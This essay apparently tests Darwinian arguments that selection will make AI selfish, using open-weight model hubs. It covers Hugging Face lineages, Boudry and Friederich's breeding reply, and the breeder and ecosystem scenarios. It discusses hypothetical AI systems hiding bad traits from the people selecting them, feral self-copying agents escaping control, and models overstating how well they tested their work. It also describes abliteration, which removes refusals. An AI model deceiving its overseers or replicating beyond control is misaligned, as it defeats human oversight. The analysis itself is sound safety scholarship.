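# Do open AI models evolve by natural selection or by human breeding? Testing Darwinian arguments about selfish AI on model hubs

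## The argument that selection will make AI selfish, and why model hubs can test it

Natural selection is the process by which a trait becomes more common in a population because the individuals that carry it leave more offspring than those that do not. Charles Darwin described it in living things, but it does not require genes or bodies, and some writers expect it to act on artificial intelligence (AI) too. They worry that the AI systems that spread best, which would make up most of the population after enough generations, may not be the ones that treat people best.

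*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is a much-discussed statement of this worry. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote mainly about future AI agents, which makes the argument hard to check today. But its first steps apply to any population, and one population of AI systems is already public. Companies and hobbyists publish open-weight models, whose learned parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and alter, on public sites called model hubs. Other people copy, change and combine these models, or lose interest in them, often leaving a record of which model came from which. The largest hub, Hugging Face, listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026, according to the counter on its *Models* page.

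### From three conditions to selfish machines

Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. Individuals must differ (variation). Later individuals must tend to resemble the ones they came from (heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention). The variants must propagate at different rates (differential fitness). An AI model's fitness is the number of copies or altered versions it is expected to leave over a stated period.

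Suppose a hub holds 100 models that differ in their refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that a model declines. Fifty models refuse 90% of the requests and 50 refuse 10%, so the average is 50%. Over the next year, each high-refusing model gives rise to one new model and each low-refusing model to three, and every new model keeps its parent's rate. The new generation has 50 high refusers and 150 low refusers, so its average refusal rate is 30%. This fall requires all the conditions for selection. If all the models had refused equally often, there would have been no differences for selection to act on. If the new models had picked up one of the two rates at random, regardless of their parents' rates, the average would have stayed near 50%. If every model had given rise to two new ones, the mix would not have changed. The result does not depend on who copied the models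 or why.

Hendrycks thinks AI development easily meets all three conditions. He expects many AI systems rather than one, because abilities improve gradually and because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. He thinks retention requires only that a new system resemble an older one, whether because someone copied, modified or imitated it. Even a model trained from scratch meets this condition, since its makers reuse architectures and datasets that worked before. He treats fitness much like demand for a product, and gives web browsers as an example. Chrome gained features such as tabs and pop-up blocking, users moved to it, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 in favour of a browser that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

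The browser example also shows that meeting the conditions is not in itself a reason for alarm, since almost anything that people copy with changes will meet them. The conclusion that selection will make AI selfish depends on two further premises.

One claim is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks defines this as behaviour that helps spread an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends to be selfish. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it and become the fluke's next host. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, so that the mother is ready to mate again sooner. Neither animal means any harm. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves a person jobless often behaves selfishly in the same sense. He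 grants that cooperation can evolve in some settings, as it has among ants, but argues that AI development is not one of them. He also argues that mechanisms such as reciprocity and kin selection (favouring relatives who share one's genes) are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards people.

The words "often at the expense of others" are important to the premise. Without them, selfish behaviour is whatever helps a thing to propagate, so selection favours it almost by definition, and a popular translation model is selfish because people keep copying it. The premise is a substantial claim about the world only if "selfish" implies harm to others. Any test of it therefore has to look for that harm and can't rely on a trait's popularity.

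The other premise is that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development. Hendrycks imagines one company that instructs its AI agent never to break the law and a rival that instructs its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it sometimes does better, and other firms adopt agents like it. After months without a visible error, managers drop their checks to save money. They give the agents vaguer goals, then bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AI systems design their successors, possibly going through many generations within minutes, and the original designers' intentions have less and less influence. A careful developer cannot stop this alone, because less careful ones will build the agents that win. As evidence that competition already reduces safety, Hendrycks cites the shift from Deep Blue, IBM's 1997 chess computer,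 whose explicit rules people could read, to deep learning systems that play better but whose workings people understand less. He concludes from the two premises that, probably, "the most influential AI agents will be selfish".

His list of traits that could raise an AI's fitness is more mixed than his conclusion suggests. It starts with being useful to the user, followed by merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining power and resources. Merely appearing useful is a problem for optimists because it can spread through people's free choices. When trainers reward answers they believe are true, a model can learn to agree with their mistaken beliefs, and users may like it more as a result.

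### Cowen's complaint and the three claims

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a 2023 post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks made verbal arguments where he needed a formal model. Cowen noted that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and he could not see why anyone would reach so extreme a conclusion without one.

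Cowen's simpler argument is that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. They preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, for instance, so for a while AI should evolve to please its users. Cowen allowed that some users might want a ruthless agent, but doubted that most do, since most employers do not look for ruthless staff. He also drew on the theory of contracts between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who may shirk. People could set terms for AI agents as they do for human ones. Depending on what one assumes about the agents' attitude to risk, the terms would either work perfectly or leave the agents shirking somewhat but still doing a fair amount of work. If the agents shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which is also a form of selection.

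The point about pleasing users identifies a real gap, since the story of the two companies describes the rule-breaking agent's advantage but omits the customers who would rather not employ it. But it doesn't refute the argument, because what pleases a user can differ from what is good for the user, as with flattery. A formal model would need observations of how often the two differ and which one spreads when they do.

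To find such facts it helps to break the argument into three claims that observers can check separately:

1. The minimal conditions hold. Models differ, their descendants resemble them, and the differences affect how many descendants they leave.
2. Selection does not run through human choice. Which models multiply does not depend on people picking the ones they want.
3. Selection favours traits that spread at human expense.

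Hendrycks does not list them in this way, and his position on human choice takes some interpreting. He counts market demand as a source of fitness, so he accepts that people do much of the choosing at first. But he denies that their hopes for AI will continue to determine its nature once competition is fierce enough. Critics dispute this when they reply that people breed AI much as they breed dogs.

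Evidence for one of the claims is not evidence for the others. A kennel meets the minimal conditions, even though a breeder makes every choice in it. Selection can also harm people while they are still making the choices. Hendrycks mentions companies that imitate TikTok and push addictive short clips onto their users, a harmful trait that spreads because people keep choosing it. Showing that people select every model on a hub would therefore refute the claim about choice but not the claim about harm.

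### How a model hub works

Anyone with an account can publish on Hugging Face, and publishers include large companies such as IBM and Alibaba, university groups and individuals. Some accounts specialise in reworking other people's models. One of these, the community account Unsloth, is the third-largest source of derivatives, according to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories (the online folders that hold models, datasets and small applications) in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey.

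A base model is one that its makers trained from scratch. A derivative is a model that someone made from an earlier one, and Hugging Face recognises four kinds:

- A fine-tune results from training an existing model further on new data, for example on medical questions or on conversations in a particular style.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when a user attaches it. The hub holds hundreds of thousands of adapters of the popular LoRA type, each made for a particular base model, as *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) notes.
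- A quantization is a copy that stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to roughly a quarter. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises makers to give such copies a repository of their own, which is why they appear in the counts as separate models.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more parents. In a simple case the maker only chooses the proportions in which to blend them, and *Model Merging* (2026) describes this as work for consumer hardware. Merges made up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, though they are much rarer on the hub as a whole.

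The record of parentage depends mostly on the uploader. A model's page can include a document called a model card, which has a structured section where the uploader can name one or more base models. Hugging Face explains that the site then infers which of the four relations applies, unless the uploader states it. Chains of these links form a lineage. But the field is optional, and Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation* tells learners that model cards are optional too. Links are sometimes added late. In *add base model metadata*, davanstrien, a Hugging Face staff member, proposed adding the missing parent to one of IBM's Granite models so that its family tree would show.

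The declared link between a model and its parent is sometimes doubtful. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* collected adapters for one Llama model and had to discard some whose weights did not have the right shape for the parent the uploader had named. A survey of 1.82 million models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found at least one missing or incorrect critical field in 96% of them. That figure covers more than parentage, so it does not mean that 96% of the family links are wrong. But because uploaders declare the parent themselves, a careful study would check it against the weights.

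Each model's listing also shows downloads and likes. A download means that a computer fetched the model's files, whether for a new user or for an automated system that fetches the same files every night, so the count doesn't show whether anyone found the model good. A like means that a logged-in user clicked a button. The two counts can diverge widely. In the October 2026 listing, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B had 7.52 million downloads and about 18,600 likes, while an image model from the account Comfy-Org had 3.1 million downloads and 516 likes. Neither count measures fitness in the sense above, because a model with many downloads may have no derivatives.

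Still, the population is large and growing fast. According to AI World, the first million models took more than 1,000 days to accumulate from March 2022, when tracking began, and the second million took 335. Success is also very uneven. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads, while about 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Traits that matter to the argument vary too. Of the 30 models on the first page of the October listing, four had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. Makers use these labels for models from which they have tried to remove refusals or content restrictions, so refusal rate is a good trait to track.

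### One family: IBM's Granite

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and described one of them closely. It consists of Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and its 146 derivatives, many of them by outside developers. The base model had 18 children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children of their own, so the other 128 derivatives all descend from those two. One left far more offspring than the other. The tree spanned five generations when the researchers took their snapshot.

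These models show much of what Lewontin's conditions require: they differ, at least in precision and training, and their numbers of descendants differ enormously. But some of that inequality arises because people mostly make a quantization in order to run it. Laufer and colleagues find across the hub that quantizations are far less likely than fine-tunes to have offspring. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the 13 quantizations without offspring lost a struggle for existence.

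The two fine-tunes that developers built on are harder to interpret. Developers may have chosen them because the models answered questions better, because a well-known account had published them, or because they were available first. The tree shows which model each one came from, but not why developers chose it. It also omits derivatives whose makers never declared a parent and copies that stayed on private machines.

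These gaps set the order of the checks. The first step is to choose a criterion for telling breeding from natural selection before looking at the data, since the same family tree could illustrate either. The minimal conditions then require measuring how closely derivatives resemble their parents, which large lineage studies have begun to estimate, and how much of the difference in derivatives' success remains after allowing for chance and for changes that makers introduce on purpose. The next step is to ask who does the selecting on a hub and whether any trait spreads at users' expense. The last is to address the objection that models on a hub do not copy themselves, and to ask how far any finding would apply to the autonomous agents that Hendrycks had in mind.

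## The criterion: what separates breeding from natural selection

Charles Darwin had to tell the same two processes apart in farm animals and garden plants. *The Origin of Species* (1859) opens with breeders, whose results his readers could see, and then turns to a natural process that has similar effects without a breeder. In "Selection by Man", a chapter of *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), he divided selection into methodical, unconscious and natural.

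### Darwin's three kinds of selection

A breeder practises methodical selection when he systematically tries to change a breed to fit a standard he has set beforehand. Sir John Sebright, a pigeon breeder, used to say that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In Saxony, men selected merino sheep as a trade. They put the sheep on a table and studied them three times, months apart, marking and grading each animal so that only the best would breed.

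Unconscious selection needs no such plan. People keep the animals they value most and get rid of the others, with no thought of changing the breed. A man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from his own best, and Darwin did not doubt that this habit, continued for centuries, would modify any breed. Two sheep farmers, Buckley and Burgess, each kept a flock descended purely from the same Leicester stock for more than fifty years. By the end the flocks looked like different varieties, though neither man had wanted that. (Chance in which sheep happened to breed may have contributed, a possibility that also complicates the evidence from model hubs.)

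In natural selection, nobody picks the parents. Darwin noticed that it can act even on animals people own, so owning a population is not the same as breeding it. Where keepers leave their livestock to find their own food for part of the year, the animals whose build suits the country do better, so one breed kept in two different countries might split into two.

Darwin added that unconscious selection blends gradually into methodical selection and that only the extreme cases are clearly distinct. Both extremes could occur on a model hub. A company that writes down how its next model should behave, trains several versions and builds on the closest match is selecting methodically. A hobbyist who looks for the best storytelling model, fine-tunes it on favourite novels and uploads the result is more like the owner of the pointers. Thousands of such choices could change what a typical model is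 like without anyone planning it.

He also observed that bred varieties differ most in the parts people value. Varieties of cabbage, grown for food, differ greatly in their leaves but hardly at all in their flowers. Varieties of heartsease, a garden pansy grown for its looks, differ in their flowers but have similar leaves. If people breed the models on a hub, related models should likewise differ most in the traits their users notice. This pattern is weaker evidence of breeding in models than in plants, because a model's maker can alter a trait directly, which would produce the same pattern without selection.

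### Whether breeding is a kind of natural selection

Some writers deny that breeding and natural selection are different things. *The causes of COVID-19*, an article on evolution and public health, quotes Caponi's view that artificial selection is a selective pressure exerted by humans. Caponi cites Robert Brandon's remark that it is "just one type of natural selection". On this view, a sheep breeder is part of the sheep's environment, just as a wolf or a hard winter is. Darwin's writing supports both sides. He listed natural selection with methodical and unconscious selection as kinds of one principle, but he also wrote in the *Origin* that man selects only for his own good and nature only for the good of the creature itself.

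In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich call the question of what counts as "natural selection" merely verbal, but they warn against switching meanings partway through an argument. In the broad sense, any population that meets Lewontin's conditions undergoes natural selection, including dogs bred in kennels. In the narrow sense, natural selection is blind, meaning that no one chooses what reproduces. Asking whether AI models evolve by natural selection or by breeding only makes sense with the narrow meaning, because with the broad one the answer could be both.

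### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Lewontin's conditions can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Boudry and Friederich therefore use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection. He compares evolving populations along several dimensions, each a feature that makes evolution more or less Darwinian. Most animals are paradigm cases, while marginal cases include slime molds, which have no clear divide between generations, and empires, which grow at different rates but have no clear moments of reproduction. Four of the dimensions are especially useful for hub models.

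Fidelity of heredity is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Selection needs copying that is good but imperfect. If offspring barely resemble their parents, an advantage disappears within a generation, and if every copy is exact, nothing new arises. Boudry and Friederich cite a mutation rate in animal and plant cells of at most about one per ten billion DNA letters copied. A downloaded model file is normally an exact copy, so the differences come from what makers do next. A quantization usually behaves much like its parent. A fine-tune can shift nearly every weight by a tiny amount, so counting altered weights, as a geneticist counts altered letters, would make it look like a very poor copy even if it answered almost every question as its parent did. Judged by their traits, hub models probably have high fidelity, except where a maker has set out to change something. For example, a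 maker who "abliterates" a model may remove nearly all of its refusals while preserving nearly all of its knowledge.

The score for abundance of variation is also high. Millions of models differ in size, language, style and how often they refuse requests. The count overstates the variation, because several quantizations of one model may differ in little except precision. Boudry and Friederich treat most computer viruses as marginal cases for a similar reason. Some viruses spread faster than others, but the copies do not mutate. Most of the useful variation on a hub is therefore probably among fine-tunes, adapters and merges.

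Smoothness of the fitness landscape is harder to judge. The landscape is an imaginary map on which similar designs lie close together and height stands for fitness. If it is smooth, each small improvement brings a few more offspring, so selection can build a complicated trait step by step. If it is jagged, a small change can be ruinous, and a population may get stuck on a low peak. Some changes to a model are gradual. For example, merging a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests with a close relative that refuses 10% may give rates in between, depending on the proportions. But a model's success can change abruptly. A model slightly too large for a common graphics card may lose most of its potential users, and the top model in a ranking may get attention that the runner-up does not. A middling score for smoothness seems reasonable, but it is a guess without measurements of fitness across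 many similar models.

The last dimension is dependence on intrinsic features, meaning how far an individual's success comes from its own characteristics. Suppose a famous company and an unknown student upload the same weights, and the company's copy gets 50 derivatives while the student's gets none. The difference can't come from the weights, but the publisher's name, the release date and a place near the top of a list could all plausibly affect who builds on a model. Hub models probably score lower here than on the other dimensions, perhaps much lower. If they do, a trait can become common just because a well-known publisher's models had it.

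On these scores, hub models are fairly close to the paradigm cases in heredity and variation, and further away on the rest. The scores do not show whether anyone is breeding the models, since dogs bred in a well-run kennel could score high on all four. Boudry and Friederich therefore give most weight to another dimension, how much intelligent agents direct the process.

### The reply to Hendrycks

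Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but note that these don't specify where variation comes from or why some variants reproduce more than others. In AI development, they argue, people with some foresight largely determine both. Engineers can predict, imperfectly, what a change will do. They can replace a whole design at once, whereas animals and plants mostly evolve through small genetic changes. They also borrow freely from each other, so a good idea in one lineage soon spreads to many others. Boudry and Friederich therefore consider AI a marginal Darwinian case.

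Hubs fit this description less well than the large laboratories do. A new base model may be a leap, but most derivatives are modest changes to existing models. Borrowing is common, though. Merges mix lineages openly, and two makers who train on the same public dataset can give unrelated models the same new trait, which a family tree of models won't show. Boudry and Friederich expect open release to make such borrowing especially frequent, and they think natural selection weakens as lineages mix. That seems too strong, because bacteria often pass genes between lineages and antibiotics still select for resistance in them. Borrowing makes ancestry harder to trace and heredity harder to measure, but some variants can still multiply faster than others.

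Foresight matters more to Boudry and Friederich's case because it affects which traits selection will favour. They accuse Hendrycks of using a broad sense of natural selection to show that AI systems undergo it, then shifting to a narrower one by predicting selfishness from what blind selection has done to animals. In an appendix, Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, saying it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not matter for Lewontin's conditions, but reply that it greatly affects which traits to expect.

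Dogs are their main example. Dogs vary, pass on their temperaments and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet all the conditions. Yet people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, and they often put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least keep it from breeding. Fighting dogs are more aggressive because their breeders wanted aggression. The outcome depends on what the breeder wants, so selection alone is not a reason to expect selfishness.

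Boudry and Friederich consider it permissible but pointless to call cocker spaniels selfish for inducing people to make more of them. Biologists speak of "selfish genes" because it helps to explain traits that no one chose. When a breeder has chosen floppy ears because they are cute, the breeder's taste already explains them.

The dog argument is a good answer to the inference from selection to selfishness, but the two sides use the word "selfish" somewhat differently. For Hendrycks, behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at others' expense can be selfish whatever the system intends. Boudry and Friederich reserve the full sense for an agent that understands its own situation and has an unconditional goal of continuing to exist. A model that gains users by flattering them could be selfish in Hendrycks's sense without being such an agent. The argument is therefore more reassuring about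 machines that want to dominate people than about machines that people are unwise to like.

Boudry and Friederich also consider whether competition between companies could override what breeders want. They point to aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed hard, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They make a similar argument about nuclear power. Both examples involve harms that the public could see and blame on somebody, so they are less reassuring about faults that customers do not notice or that they enjoy.

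Breeders also face hidden faults. Boudry and Friederich grant that engineers do not understand the inner workings of deep learning systems well, but reply that farmers bred plants for millennia without knowing about DNA. Experiments sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous because a dormant gene became active again. Such ignorance makes breeding riskier but not blind, because the farmer still decides which potatoes to plant.

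An AI system that knew how people were selecting it might hide its bad traits. Boudry and Friederich accept that a selfish system would try this, but call the objection circular because it assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. To count as Darwinian, the deception would have to grow over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers successfully selecting against it. They know of no convincing reason to expect that. The charge of circularity is fair if selection is supposed to have created the first selfish system, but it is weaker if the trait came from somewhere else, such as training, and selection then spread it.

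Boudry and Friederich concede that a domesticated AI may still be dangerous, since an army could breed systems to be lethal. More importantly, they also concede that domestication can end. An animal population goes feral when it escapes human control and reproduces by itself. AI systems would likewise be feral if they copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money, they agree with Hendrycks that the results could be gravely dangerous. They cannot rule out that this will happen, through human error or because someone arranges it. They add that very intelligent feral systems might plan their own evolution, in which case their reproduction would be outside human control but not blind.

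### Breeders and ecosystems

Virus evolution researcher Viktor Müller, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry draw nearly the same line in *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), but they are far more worried about which side of it AI will end up on. In their breeder scenario, humans impose the criteria for fitness and control reproduction, while in their ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They write that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems.

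Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates these scenarios with domestication and with blind or feral evolution. Two examples from the debate show what he means. Tierra is a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. No one picks the winners, and parasites evolve. The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues see it as a small step towards an ecosystem. Boudry counts it as breeding because, although the loop runs by itself, an agent's chance of having offspring depends largely on its scores in coding tests that people selected.

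His point is sound, but people can choose the target of selection and still get a result they don't want. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry is a professor, explains why the team finds the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. Farmers have selected traits that did not affect their ability to control an animal's reproduction. For example, breeding cows to give more milk does not make them better at escaping. AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system escape their control. Boudry answers that people have improved chess computers for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves, so it is weak evidence about how easy it would be to control an agent that can run code and use the internet.

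Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which limits testing for rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic in one conversation out of 100,000, a tester who tries 1,000 independent conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A million conversations after release would contain about ten such failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but repeats that breeders have always worked from outward traits. The process is still breeding, even though the breeder cannot select against a fault that never shows up in the tests.

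The two camps disagree about how safe breeding is, how close natural selection has come, and whether open-weight models with many independent users still count as bred. Both agree that control over reproduction is the thing to watch. The HUN-REN Centre reports that the PNAS team wants this control centralised and complete, and Boudry supports the team's proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

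### Who copies, who varies and who chooses

Control over reproduction covers at least three things. The breeder scenario combines two of them, since humans both set the criteria and control the reproducing. Control can also be partial. People feed and shelter house cats, but most cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard their domestication as incomplete at best, as Boudry and Friederich note. *Embodied artificial evolution*, an article on systems of evolving physical machines, makes a related distinction between directing selection, as breeders do, and directing reproduction, as genetic engineers do.

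Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want to turn the breeder and ecosystem scenarios into something regulators can measure. They propose checking an AI system for five properties: whether it can copy itself or start new instances, whether its changes persist and are passed on, whether something makes variants, whether anything selects among them, and whether it has access to the outside world. These checks would help find systems that can evolve, but they would not separate breeding from blind selection, because the paper's examples of selection pressure range from benchmarks, which people design, to plain survival.

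Asking three questions about each case is more informative: who or what makes the copies, who or what introduces the differences, and who or what determines which variants multiply.

| Case | Copying | Variation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebright's pigeons | The birds, in pairs that he matched | Chance | Sebright |
| Crops grown from irradiated seed | The plants, under a grower's care | Random mutations from radiation | Plant breeders |
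| House cats | The cats | Chance | Mostly the cats' own mating and survival |
| Tierra | The programs themselves | Random errors | Nobody |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Software | A language model that rewrites code | Tests that people selected |
| A fine-tune on a hub | A person or a script | The maker's training data and methods | Whoever picks it as a parent |

The copying column matters less than one might expect. Pigeons reproduce on their own and are still domesticated, and a script that uploads models on its owner's instructions does not make their evolution wild. Self-copying matters because it allows a population to multiply without anyone choosing what gets copied.

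How variation arises does not separate breeding from natural selection either. Darwin's breeders waited for variation to appear, whereas model makers produce it on purpose. This directed change can alter a population quickly, and it can look like selection in the data. But growers who irradiate seeds get random mutations and still do all the selecting themselves. A program could also rewrite its own code with great skill, and selection among its descendants would still be blind if no one chose between the results.

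That leaves choice as the criterion. The simplest test is to ask whether the trait would have spread even if the people involved had wanted something different. In the earlier example of 100 models, the average refusal rate fell from 50% to 30% because the models that refused less left more derivatives. The same fall could happen in several ways.

- Makers want models that refuse less and pick them as parents. Had they wanted strict models, the average would have risen. This is breeding for the trait, methodical or unconscious depending on whether anyone is working towards a standard.
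- Makers want models that write good code, and the best coders on the hub happen to refuse less. Nobody chose the low refusal rate, but it spread because of a choice about something else. Darwin knew of such cases and put them down to what he called correlation of growth, the tendency of one part to change along with another.
- Models act as agents with their own accounts and upload altered copies of themselves whenever a task gives them the opportunity. The low-refusing ones do it more often. People's tastes in models make no difference to the count, so the selection is blind.

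A population can contain all of these at once, so the criterion applies to a trait over a given period, not to a whole hub. A trait can also meet it partially. For example, if low refusal would have kept a third of its advantage regardless of what people wanted, blind selection accounts for about a third of that advantage.

Software that chooses on someone's behalf complicates the answer. When a person asks an agent to find the best small coding model and fine-tune it, the agent picks the parent model, but the person sets the aim, much as a landowner might leave sheep breeding to a shepherd. If an agent chose parents by standards that no person had given it, this would be neither human breeding nor blind selection but something closer to the case Boudry and Friederich describe, in which AI systems direct their own evolution. Since software agents already create a noticeable share of new repositories,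 a study should record who set the aim as well as which account uploaded the model.

A hub's records help show who copied a model and who changed it, but they are a poor guide to choice. Choice has to be inferred from which models leave descendants, and this is possible only for traits that the descendants inherit.

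## Choosing the population and measuring heredity

The next step is therefore to check how closely derivative models resemble their parents. To measure this, we must decide what counts as an individual and what counts as a parent, and neither is obvious on a model hub.

### What counts as one individual

Suppose a company publishes a language model and a hobbyist publishes a version fine-tuned for storytelling. Someone else uploads six quantizations of that version, each in its own repository, and another person publishes an adapter that makes the company's model refuse fewer requests. This population contains nine repositories but one lineage. It may contain far more than nine weight files, because developers often split a large model across several files and every download adds another copy.

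Most studies count repositories, since each has its own page, date and download count. But this method counts the six near-identical quantizations separately and gives abandoned experiments the same weight as models that people use. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, took a snapshot of about 1.05 million models in January 2025 and found that 50.8% had no label for the task they perform. The unlabelled models averaged 168 downloads, against 2,168 for the labelled ones, so excluding them removes about half the models but only a small share of the downloads.

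Counting weight files would track copying most directly, but most copies are on private machines, and the hub shows only how often people downloaded a file, not whether they later changed it.

Counting downloads by lineage changes which makers look successful. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) point out in *Economies of Open Intelligence* that a download of a derivative can count for the derivative or for its base model, and they consider both choices valid. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the account lmstudio-community, which repackages other makers' models, had 16.4% of downloads, while the Chinese company DeepSeek had 9.6%. If each download counted for the base model instead, much of lmstudio-community's share would go to the companies that trained the originals. But counting by lineage hides changes within a family, which could keep growing while its members that refuse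 harmful requests become rare.

An adapter is hard to treat as an individual because it does nothing without its base model. The refusal rate is a property of the two together, and an adapter may spread mainly because its base is popular. But a study that left adapters out would miss many of the changes people make to models.

The unit could also be a technique, such as "abliteration", the removal of refusals, which makers have applied to models from many unrelated families. An abliterated model counts against heredity if the individuals are models, because it did not inherit its parent's refusals, but it counts as reproduction if the individuals are techniques, because abliteration was successfully copied. For tracking refusal rates, the most useful unit is probably the repository, with near-identical quantizations grouped together and techniques noted separately.

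### Does selection act on whole models?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks the usual evolutionary arguments about AI are based on the wrong unit of selection. In his essay *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its errors. An animal that dies young passes nothing on, but even a poor intermediate version of a model helps to show which way to adjust the parameters. Training does not reward a model for persisting. Like Boudry and Friederich, Drexler points out that techniques spread between unrelated lineages. He therefore compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals rather than to evolution in the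 wild.

This describes training well, but on a hub people also select among whole models after training. A developer who picks one of ten published storytelling models to fine-tune copies all of its weights, including those that have nothing to do with stories. Any tendency to flatter users comes along with the prose style.

The other half of Drexler's phrase still applies on a hub. A model that nobody picks usually stays on the server, where someone may build on it a year later. A model doesn't have to do anything to survive, and it usually does nothing to get picked.

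Boudry quotes Drexler's sentence to support a stronger claim, that a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on how well it deceives anyone. He contrasts the model with a moth whose wings mimic something else. The moth understands nothing, but its genes become more common if the mimicry works. The contrast is too sharp for open-weight models. If a coding model overstates how well it has tested its work, users may trust it more, and some may build on it. Its derivatives may then have the same habit. The habit would then become more common, as the mimicry does in moths, even though the copy that misled the user gains nothing. This is a feedback loop even though it runs through people's choices, which make it breeding by the criterion of choice.

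### Missing parents and multiple parents

The next difficulty is finding out which models are related. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face have a named parent, and that 79% of models belong to a set of siblings with no derivatives of their own. Most of the available evidence about heredity therefore covers a single step, from a popular parent to its direct offspring.

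The missing parent links may not be random, which would make them a bigger problem. Someone who breaches a model's licence by removing its refusals has a reason not to name it as the parent. If many of these links are missing, refusal will look more heritable than it is.

Researchers are developing ways to fill the gaps. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to use a model's tags and configuration settings to guess how it was made when the uploader did not say. This raised the number of lineage chains with identifiable steps from 31,795 to 131,788. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) recovers the family tree without access to the weights, using the probabilities each model assigns to certain texts. The method works because a fine-tuned model inherits its parent's close fit to the parent's training examples. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026)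 compares patterns in images from 18 related and unrelated models. Models further apart on the known family tree tended to have less similar patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 153 pairs (1 means perfect agreement and 0 none).

These methods work only because models resemble their ancestors, so their success is itself evidence of heredity. They also risk circular reasoning, because a researcher who assigns parents by resemblance will inevitably find that parents and derivatives resemble each other. It is safer to infer parentage from one set of features, such as the weights, and measure heredity in another, such as refusals.

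Merges have the opposite problem, too many parents. Laufer and colleagues left them out of their comparison of relatives so that every model would have a single parent, but merges are concentrated among language models, where refusal is most relevant. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common in language than in vision. Merged language models also had on average 30% more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by their descendants' downloads.

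### Traits that pass through training data

A model can also acquire traits from a model whose weights it never received, because many makers train their models on text that another model wrote. If this teacher model often refuses requests, the student model will learn to refuse them too. The parent field on the hub names the model that supplied the starting weights, so it usually doesn't show the teacher.

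In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass in this way even when the text shows no sign of it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers, and fine-tune a student model on the rest without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes names the cat.

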